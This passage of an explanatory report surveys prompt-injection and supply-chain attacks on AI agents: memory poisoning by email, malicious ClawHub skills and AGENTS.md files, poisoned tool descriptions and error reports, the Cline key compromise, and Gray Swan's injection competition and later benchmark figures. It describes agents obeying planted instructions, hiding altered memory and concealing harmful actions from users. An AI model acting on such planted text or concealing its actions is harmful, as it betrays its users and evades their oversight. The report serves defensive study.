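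The memory attack lasts longer because some agents keep notes about their user between sessions, such as preferences, contacts and unfinished tasks. CybersecAsia describes a paper from 6 July in which a single email got an agent to store a false fact, hide the change from the user, and rely on that fact later. The attack mainly targeted OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. If the false fact were a supplier's bank account number, the agent could send a payment to that account weeks after reading the email.

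Callahan reports in *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* that the attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) and that every defence tested failed. Such rates may not hold for agents in everyday use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that an earlier memory attack achieved its high rates under idealised conditions, and that researchers still know little about how such attacks work in realistic ones.

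Also in July, the security firm LayerX got six AI browsers to copy their users' login details and send them to an attacker by getting them to treat the task as a game. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI fixed its browser, and Anthropic issued a patch that reportedly didn't work. Perplexity chose to do nothing, and the other three companies, all smaller, never replied.

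Willison (2026) describes a subtler leak from the same month, in which a web page led Claude to reveal its user's name, home city and employer through the addresses of the pages Claude visited. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

### Asking the user first

The usual safeguard against these attacks is for the agent to ask the user before it buys something or sends a message, and this stops some of them. In Claude for Chrome's default mode, a task started by a forged click still produces an approval box, and a user who hasn't asked for anything has good reason to refuse. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs silently, so Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* advises users to turn that mode off.

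A request to pay for the fake Python licence would be harder to judge. The developer has asked the agent to install something, and the agent replies that this requires a $3 key. That's believable, and a developer who opens the page to check will find supporting documentation, because the attacker designed the page to fool people as well as agents. Having to approve the payment would help a developer who looked up the library elsewhere, but many people wouldn't spend ten minutes checking a $3 purchase.

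Frequent requests make careful checking even less likely. Suppose an agent reads a hundred pages a day and asks for approval ten times. If its pages were a random sample of those that Khodayari and colleagues searched, it would encounter a page with an injection about once every three and a half years, and most of those injections would be harmless to its user. By then the user would have answered more than 12,000 requests, almost all of them legitimate. Real browsing isn't random, and attackers work to get their pages into search results, so the danger is greater for some tasks. Still, approving every request would nearly always be the right choice, which makes it hard for users to stay alert.

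Companies are also asking users to approve fewer steps. Willison reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several paid plans. In this mode, the software approves or blocks most steps itself. This spares users frequent interruptions, but they must rely on the software to identify dangerous steps.

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if the request is misleading. Researchers at Princeton University tested agents that trade cryptocurrency, using more than 150 tasks and over 500 attacks. When an attacker had planted a false record in the agent's memory, even the strongest models acted on it more than half the time. Requiring confirmation helped little, because the agent offered the attacker's address as the default when it asked the user for permission. Cryptocurrency addresses are long strings of letters and numbers, so few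 people would notice a wrong one.

Some attacks never trigger a request for the user's approval. The agent that recommends the fake DeBank site only answers a question. Claude leaked its user's details by opening web pages, and an agent that asks for approval only before purchases and messages would open those pages without asking. One version of the Comet attack ran entirely in the background, and the user saw no warning. Notebookcheck says that Zenity's attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks before acting. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack, but that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

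User approval works better when ordinary software, rather than the model, writes the request. If the payment program displays the payee and the amount, a hijacked model can't disguise a transfer to a stranger as a routine renewal. The program can also check whether the user has paid this payee before and warn them if they haven't.

The protection also depends on what triggers an approval request. A rule that requires approval only for purchases above $20 would let the $3 licence through, along with similar small purchases at the attacker's other sites. Requiring approval for every new payee would catch these purchases, but it would also interrupt an agent that shops around for the best price, which often buys from unfamiliar sellers.

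## Malicious add-ons and project files for personal and coding agents

Developers train agents to distrust instructions in emails and web pages, but an agent is supposed to follow a skill, which is an add-on that gives it instructions or code for a kind of task. Skills are often written by strangers. An attacker who gets someone to install a malicious one doesn't have to disguise instructions as ordinary content.

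OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, gave attackers many potential victims. It runs on the user's computer, and users can get skills for it from the ClawHub marketplace. According to the security firm Snyk (2026), which audited the marketplace, a skill inherits OpenClaw's ability to run commands, read and change files, read passwords and keys in configuration files, send messages by email, Slack or WhatsApp, and write to the agent's memory. Unit 42 adds that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so a malicious one can also use any account the agent is logged in to.

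### How a skill gives instructions

A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and any scripts the skill needs. The user copies the folder from the marketplace or asks the agent to. SKILL.md describes what the skill is for and then gives the steps. When a task fits that description, the agent reads the steps and carries them out.

An add-on's text can serve as both documentation and instructions for an agent. Many manuals tell the reader to install another program first, and an agent that can run commands may download and start that program immediately, without waiting for a person to do it. According to The Hacker News, Koi Security found 335 skills on ClawHub that listed a fake prerequisite, which was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. The skills' names suggested that they tracked cryptocurrency wallets or summarised YouTube videos. A person who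 followed the setup steps by hand would also have infected their computer.

Publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. Nobody reviewed or signed the skills, and by default OpenClaw did not run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. In Snyk's data, daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February.

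### Careless and malicious skills

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them (36.8%) and at least one critical flaw in 534 (13.4%). Its reviewers confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious, and eight of these were still on ClawHub when Snyk published its results on 5 February. The headline of Snyk's announcement nevertheless refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", about nineteen times the number its reviewers confirmed.

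Many of the other flaws look like the work of careless authors. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a separate account of the audit by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, explains that the less severe categories flag exposure to risk and don't imply bad intent. For example, 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch outside material, which is often their whole purpose but exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection. TechInformed reports that Snyk also found 283 skills that exposed passwords or keys.

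In Snyk's announcement, 10.9% of skills have a password or key written into them, but in its later account the figure is 0.7%, or 34 skills. The announcement also gives 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so somebody may have copied that figure into the wrong row.

A skill can also be dangerous without being malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one from Moltbook, a social network for agents, that re-downloaded its instructions every few hours. Whoever controlled Moltbook's server could have changed what every user's agent did, and a reviewer who read the published file wouldn't have seen the new instructions.

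Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. Koi counted 341 among 2,857 skills, or 12%, while the academic audit *ClawdPwned* judged 49 of 2,556 likely to be malicious, or 1.9%. Unit 42 cites an estimate of about 17% from the security firm Bitdefender. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports the highest count, 1,184 malicious packages, and traces them to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. Much of the variation may therefore come from when each team looked and how it treated near-identical copies. None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything.

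Snyk says that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true if people chose skills at random. People who install only well-known skills probably face a lower risk, because Snyk found no critical flaws in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, another directory. But popularity is not a reliable guide to safety, because skill authors can inflate download numbers, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with many downloads.

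Snyk also reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But the team had found those skills by reviewing what its scanners flagged, so the test can't show how many malicious skills the scanners missed.

### What ClawHub changed

On 2 or 3 February, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. Within a week, ClawHub had begun sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*).

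OpenClaw says that VirusTotal first checks a skill against its database of known files. If the skill is new, a language model reads its text and scripts and describes what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day in case a skill has changed.

The project admits this is "not a silver bullet" because a harmful instruction in ordinary language won't match a virus signature. The language model may recognise such an instruction, but an attacker can try to mislead it, just as phishers have tried to mislead AI email filters.

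Snyk and Koi did their counts before the scanning could have had much effect, so the results don't show how safe ClawHub is now. The problem has also spread well beyond OpenClaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report more than a million skills on skills.sh, and ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* notes that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw all accept the same format. Directories have started to display scan results, which helps people who read a skill's page before installing it. In March, one skill's page on skills.sh (2026) showed a "Fail" from Snyk, with a critical warning about a suspicious download.

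### The compromised Cline release

Coding agents attract attackers because they run on computers that often hold the keys to a company's software. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, lost control of one of its keys in early 2026. Cline's *Post-mortem* describes what happened.

On 21 December 2025, the company set up an agent running on Claude to sort issues, the public bug reports and requests filed on GitHub. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run commands while reading it, so an injection in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code.

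Cline had allowed the agent to read the source code but not to change it or access the keys for publishing new versions. But the agent shared temporary storage with the automated process that built each night's release, which did have those keys. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore get the keys by tampering with the shared storage. As with EchoLeak, someone reviewing only the agent's own permissions would have missed the danger.

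The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. Within half an hour, the company removed the agent and began replacing its own keys. But it deleted the wrong key for npm, the public library from which developers install JavaScript packages, so the exposed key kept working. On 17 February, somebody used that key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw.

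The release stayed up for about eight hours. ThreatCluster's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines*, a summary of a report in The Register, reports over 4,000 downloads. Fewer computers may have been affected, since one developer may download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Cline found no other change to the package and no theft of user data, but the same key would have let the attacker publish malware.

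Cline explained how an injection could have exposed the key, but didn't identify an issue that did so or say who took the key. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly process, so the attack probably began with an injection.

### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Developers often keep a file called AGENTS.md in a project's folder to tell coding agents which tools to use and how to run tests. An agent reads the file when it starts work and treats it much like a request from the user. Weizman and Samet's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (Forever Security, 22 October 2026) describes a malicious AGENTS.md that they found in a customer's Downloads folder.

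The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but a section near the end contained instructions for Codex to change its settings and install function-color, an npm package belonging to a known malware campaign. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran, and npm has since removed the package. The report documents an attempt on one computer and no infection.

Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever suspects it came from a web page, because a page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer tested this with Forever's demonstration page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notice, while Brave asked first. The user would still have to start an agent in that folder for the attack to work, perhaps to tidy it up.

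Forever says about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, and a single employee may be enough for a company to count, so the figure is not the share of developers at risk.

When the researchers tried the file on Codex, the agent ran the specified program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions would run the attacker's command in any folder.

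For Claude Code, the team wrote a different file, which tried to expose the user's login token by redirecting the agent's traffic. It worked about half the time. The two rates aren't a fair comparison of the products, because the attacks were different and only the Codex file came from a criminal.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents behaved as designed. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that neither company had responded publicly by 2 November. But the companies could change the design so that agents refuse to trust instruction files in Downloads, or ask for approval before changing settings for the whole computer. Markovic reports that Claude Code normally asks before a change like the one in the test.

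A single file can now reach more agents. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no instruction file in Claude Code's own format.

Other project files can also mislead agents. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in README files, which explain how to set up a project, led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN programme in which a project that looked clean put Claude Code at risk.

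Sometimes a company creates the danger by mistake. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers checked 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies for files that guide AI systems around a website. On 120 sites, such a file pointed to a software package or web domain that nobody had registered, so a criminal could have claimed the name. The researchers claimed a handful themselves and published harmless test packages. Within an hour, a machine had run one and contacted their server.

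### Tool descriptions and tool results

An agent also reads a description of each tool it can use. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use outside services, and a stranger may have written their descriptions. In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the risk with a tool that appeared to the user only to add numbers. The full description, which the model received but the user did not see, contained instructions to read private files and include their contents when calling the tool.

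Security firms now scan for malicious add-ons. The scanner Snyk used in its skills audit, which still carried Invariant's name, can also check tool servers. But checking a tool's description once isn't enough if its owner can change it later. One of the July 2026 studies found this weakness in connectors.

A legitimate tool with an accurate description can also deliver an attacker's text. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Agentjacking* described an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The security firm Tenet planted a false error report containing a command presented as Sentry's advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent ran the command. Tenet hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and reported an 85% success rate. Scanning Sentry's tool description would not have prevented the attack, because the command was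 in the data the tool returned.

### Comparison with ordinary software supply-chain attacks

Programmers have long installed packages written by strangers from npm and PyPI, the package registries for JavaScript and Python. Attackers upload packages with names close to popular ones, publish malicious packages of their own, or hide harmful commands in the scripts that run during installation. Snyk found lookalike names and malicious uploads among skills too, with harmful commands in the setup instructions instead of installation scripts.

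Wide access to the user's computer is an old problem that skills share with many traditional packages. The altered Cline release, for example, installed another program on developers' computers through an ordinary npm script, without an agent having to read anything. Snyk argues that skills are more dangerous partly because traditional packages run in isolation, but often they don't.

The newer problem is harmful instructions written in plain language. A scanner can look for code that resembles known malware, but an instruction to send a customer list to some address contains no code and could be legitimate in another skill. HackerNoob Tips cites a study that found 84.2% of vulnerabilities in SKILL.md files, which a tool that checks only scripts would miss.

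So far, though, most of the malicious skills that researchers have found also relied on conventional malware. All 76 that Snyk confirmed contained malicious code patterns, and 91% combined these with prompt injection. Nearly all of the 341 that Koi found installed the same well-known stealer. Antivirus software may catch a stealer however it arrives, although ThreatDown warns that such software often overlooks activity by a trusted agent. Skills that do harm through language alone may be underrepresented in these counts because they are harder to find.

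Language models can help find malicious add-ons and project files. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, distributed as part of a coding challenge, that antivirus engines missed for several days. VirusTotal's language model flagged it by analyzing what the settings would do.

Cleaning up can also be harder because a malicious skill can write notes to the agent's memory, and these may remain after the user deletes the skill. Snyk therefore advises users to check memory files for changes they didn't make.

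### Signing, review and restricted permissions

A digital signature can show who published a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it since. After the February incident, Cline stopped using long-lived npm keys, so someone who stole an old key could no longer publish a release with it. Each release now carries a signed record linking it to a particular version of the source code and the automated process that built it.

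An attack on Cursor's marketplace on 29 October showed that it matters where add-ons are checked. Cursor is a code editor with its own agent, and its users can install Claude Code as an extension. For about eleven hours, the marketplace offered a version of that extension with a backdoor that tried to give an attacker remote access. Cursor's *Security notice* says at most 5,000 users were affected. On most computers the remote access would have failed for lack of administrator rights, anoni.net reports, but the backdoor still sent details of the machine to the attacker.

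The malicious version appeared under Anthropic's verified account, and Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. The attackers used a stolen marketplace credential, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). Earlier in the break-in, they had found other credentials in stored records of coding agents' sessions. If Cursor had required a signature made with a key that only Anthropic held, the attackers could not have distributed the malicious version with the marketplace account alone. Signing would have offered less protection against the malicious skills on ClawHub, because attackers can sign skills they create themselves.

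Human review can catch some of those skills but can't keep up with the volume. At 500 new skills a day and 20 minutes each, a marketplace would need about 21 full-time reviewers working every day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that scanners hold back skills with critical findings until a person reviews them. If 13.4% of new skills had critical findings, the same share as on ClawHub, 67 a day would need review. Three reviewers could handle that number, but any malicious skills the scanners missed would still get through.

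A skill's behavior can also change after it passes review. About 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetch outside material that controls what they do, and daily scans of the published folder may miss changes made on someone else's server. NVIDIA recommends pinning each package to an exact version and monitoring files such as AGENTS.md for unexpected changes. Pinning would have protected Cursor users from the October update, but it also delays security fixes until someone approves them.

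Restricting each skill's permissions can limit the damage when a malicious skill passes every check. A skill that summarises videos, for example, does not need to read saved passwords or send email. The software has to enforce these limits separately for each skill, because a skill that inherits all the agent's permissions can ignore limits written only in its instructions.

Cline drew a similar conclusion about its issue-sorting agent. It called the agent's setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands). Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. This is the same separation of reading from acting that is recommended for invoices.

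A coding agent is harder to restrict because developers want it to install packages and run programs. A company can run it on a disposable virtual machine that holds no passwords or publishing keys and can contact only approved addresses. A malicious package could steal little there, but it could still alter the code the agent is writing, so somebody has to check that code before it goes into the company's product.

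## How often attacks succeed in tests: the public prompt injection competition

Tenet's 85% success rate against coding agents is for a single attack that its researchers already had working, so it doesn't show how many other ideas would have failed. The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition in hijacking AI agents and counted the failures as well as the successes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI's findings about attacks that carry over between models came from the same competition.

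The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, was 3.2% overall in the competition. It ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could try an attack and see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The researchers counted every try as an attempt. If they had counted only the 67,634 submissions, the same successes would have produced an overall rate of 12.8%.

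### What the participants had to do

The competition lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. In each of its 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task and the attacker tried to make it take a specific harmful action. The attacker could write in only one place, such as an email, a product review or a code comment.

In 18 scenarios the agent used tools in areas such as shopping, healthcare, finance and home automation. In another 15 it was a coding agent working on a software project. The remaining eight involved computer use, in which the agent looks at screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard.

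In one tool scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a warning about a contract deadline and a fake marketing email written by the attacker. The attacker wants the assistant to mark the warning as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The researchers chose harmful actions that were close to the assistant's normal tasks, such as marking emails as read. A filter that looks for unusual tool calls might miss them.

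OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and CAISI gave feedback on them. Anthropic had also proposed the competition, and its models did best. Favouritism by the participants probably doesn't explain this result, because the website hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each person.

### Concealment and the two judges

To count as successful, an attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to be above 7. One criterion was always concealment, which required that the answer give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

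Many products let users inspect the agent's tool calls, but the list can be long and technical, and a user who has delegated a task to save time will often read only the final answer. If that answer looks normal, the user has no reason to change a password or call the bank.

Thirty-two scenarios used both checks. Two used only the language model, and seven used only the program, so successful attacks in those seven were not necessarily concealed. The researchers chose the threshold of 7 based on their experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on these results.

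Most attacks counted as successes only if they were also concealed, so the headline rates understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the concealment check on the final answer. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of such cases passed. Since 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded overall, it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of them. A user can respond sooner if the agent discloses a harmful action, such as sending her files to a stranger, but disclosure doesn't undo the harm.

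### Differences between settings and models

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against tool-using agents, 3.1% against computer-use agents and 2.5% against coding agents. Gray Swan built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tools in the other scenarios. This difference may have made the coding scenarios harder for attackers. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the real records looked more like the models' safety training data. If so, the less realistic scenarios may have made agents look easier to hijack than they are.

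A model's average can also hide a weakness in one kind of work. The attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5% overall, but 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. The overall rate would have been little help to a company that wanted an agent to operate a booking website.

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. The researchers compared the attack success rate for each model with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly more resistant (correlation −0.31), but with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

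Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models: 0.5% of the time for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. That pattern no longer held in a browser test that Anthropic published in July 2026, where attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 without safeguards and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Both sets of results fit the explanation given by the competition's researchers, that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

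### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on the others. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25–64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

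An attacker therefore can't develop attacks on a weak, freely downloadable model and expect them to work on the strongest one. But someone who finds a way past the strongest model may be able to attack users of many other products with few changes to the attack. Forty-four attacks is a small sample. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

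Some attacks also worked on many tasks. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Many successful attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. Against Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. The competition tested each attack only once per model, so its successes include some attacks that worked by chance, and its failures include some that would have worked on another try.

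### What a 0.5% rate means over many attempts

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt. At a success rate of 0.5%, that chance is about 39% for 100 attempts and 92% for 500, so an attacker who could keep trying would probably get through.

The competition's results show that the attempts were not independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 in the 37 scenarios that count towards the published rates, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding and participants had spread them evenly across scenarios, every attempt would have failed in about seven scenarios. Instead, every attempt failed in 24. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

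Other tests show the same clustering. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, an attack would almost certainly have succeeded within 50. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on computer use with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have had at least one success.

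The formula can therefore overstate the risk to a single agent doing a single task. If that task is hard to attack, 500 attempts may achieve no more than 50. When someone attacks many agents, the average success rate still gives the expected number of successes, whether or not the attempts are independent, but a few kinds of task may account for nearly all of them.

The formula also leaves out learning. The success rate against each model stayed roughly constant throughout the competition. Participants could reword failed attacks and try again, which should have raised the rate over time. If the models had only a limited number of weaknesses, the rate should have fallen as participants used them up. These two effects may have cancelled out. Participants may also have kept the rate steady by reusing attacks, because the researchers removed exact duplicates but counted slightly altered copies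 as new attacks.

### Why real attacks may succeed less often, or more

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to this kind of attack, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see which tools the agent had already used and read its conversation before writing their text. They also knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. By contrast, the criminal behind the October invoices had to guess whether the controller had an email agent at all.

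Gray Swan also tested the models without the filters that some vendors normally place around them. Most of the models ran with "thinking" turned off, so they did not work through the problem in text before acting. Turning it on may help, but it doesn't always. In the later tests, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it. In Anthropic's July browser test, however, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 17.8% without thinking and 31.5% with it.

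"Upper bound" describes participants' access well but their skill less well. The rates average the attempts of beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes, so an expert's own rate could be well above 0.5%. The prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack, whereas a criminal hoping to collect on an $88,000 invoice would have reason to spend weeks on one. The competition also allowed only a single planted text, so it doesn't measure attacks that build up over several exchanges.

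### How developers train models to resist injection

Developers train models on examples of attacks. One example might contain a request to summarise a document, a document with a planted instruction, and two possible responses, one that summarises the document and one that obeys the instruction. Training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The examples also have to include instructions that the model should follow, or it would learn to ignore a document even when the user has asked it to do what the document says.

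A developer can also train the model on whole tasks while another model attacks it, rewarding the first model for finishing the task without obeying the attacker. OpenAI similarly used an attacking model to find weaknesses in Atlas.

This kind of training has helped some models more than others. Meta's SecAlign 70B, one of the 13 models in the competition, is named after a method for training models to resist injection. Anyone can download it, and the downloadable models were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models.

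Since training can't rule out a successful attack, developers add other defences. Anthropic describes probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In Claude's auto mode, a classifier (a model trained to sort things into categories) also checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic also monitors real use and hires outside testers, but says that even together its safeguards "are not a guarantee".

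### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Developers can improve a model until it resists every attack in a fixed test, but an attacker can write new ones. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

A more recent example is Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which searches for attack text that works and improves with practice. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Shade had succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded 90.93% of the time against the same model in the same scenarios.

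The stronger attacker had practised on the 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage a real attacker would rarely have. Anthropic calls this a useful stress test and doesn't expect such rates in ordinary use. But the success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% only because the attacker was better. Someone who saw only the first figure might have thought Opus 5 was almost immune.

Anthropic's probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21%, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Whether the probes would have protected a user therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker could make before somebody noticed. Sending 200 strange emails to the same company would probably attract attention, but testing attacks on one's own copy of the product might not.

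### Anthropic's browser tests since 2025

When Anthropic previewed its Chrome extension in 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded in 23.6% of tests without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases. Anthropic has since published much lower attack success rates for browser agents. The 2026 tests in the table allowed ten attempts per scenario, and the models had thinking turned on.

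| Test | Model or product | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 123 cases | Chrome extension preview | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 scenarios | Opus 5 | 2.1% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 is newer than the 2025 models, yet its rate without safeguards was higher than the preview's, probably because the later test used harder attacks. The table therefore can't show a steady trend, and comparisons within a single test are more informative. In July, the same set of scenarios produced rates of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.7% for Opus 5, which is good evidence that Opus 5 was more resistant to those attacks.

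The zeros also call for caution. Anthropic says that testers developed the attacks in the September test against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. The attackers were not trying to get around auto mode, which combined the safeguards in this test. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of all such attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

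### When two figures can't be compared

A model's measured attack success rate can change between reports even when the model hasn't. Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks collected in its competitions, and Anthropic uses it to report the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. For Opus 5, this chance was 2.0% in Anthropic's July report and 4.8% in its September report. Between the two reports, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, and Anthropic changed how it ran its models in the test.

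Some Claude models have filters for requests connected with hacking or biological weapons. When a filter blocks a request, an older model may answer instead. The second change is that, since September, Anthropic has included these substitutions in its injection tests, because its customers encounter them too.

In the coding test with the earlier version of Shade, a filter meant to stop people misusing Claude sent 95% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, an older model. The reported attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but no attacks succeeded in the 369 requests it answered itself, so the figure mostly describes Opus 4.8. The filter had made the coding agent easier for somebody else to hijack. The requests that passed the filter may have contained weaker attacks, so these results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest.

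Testing mistakes can also change the figures. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had let Claude 5 models think. Under that label, the attack success rate against Opus 5 in computer use was 0.39% in July. With thinking turned off, it was 3.57% in September, although the substitutions may account for some of the difference.

Anthropic wrote in April that there was no rigorous standard way to compare how well agents resist injection, that each company used its own methods, and that nobody independently verified the results. Gray Swan's benchmark partly addresses this problem by testing several companies' models with the same attacks. In the July results, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that OpenAI model.

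In the September version, the results were 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested those models through their makers' public services, which may include extra safeguards. Models that were targeted in the competition that supplied the attacks usually do worse, because participants wrote some of the attacks specifically for them. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, and in September it left such models out.

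These rates should not be assumed to hold for OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4, because a new generation can differ greatly from the last. Of the attacks Dziemian and colleagues collected, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's models have also changed since the September tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

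### Whether a low rate is low enough

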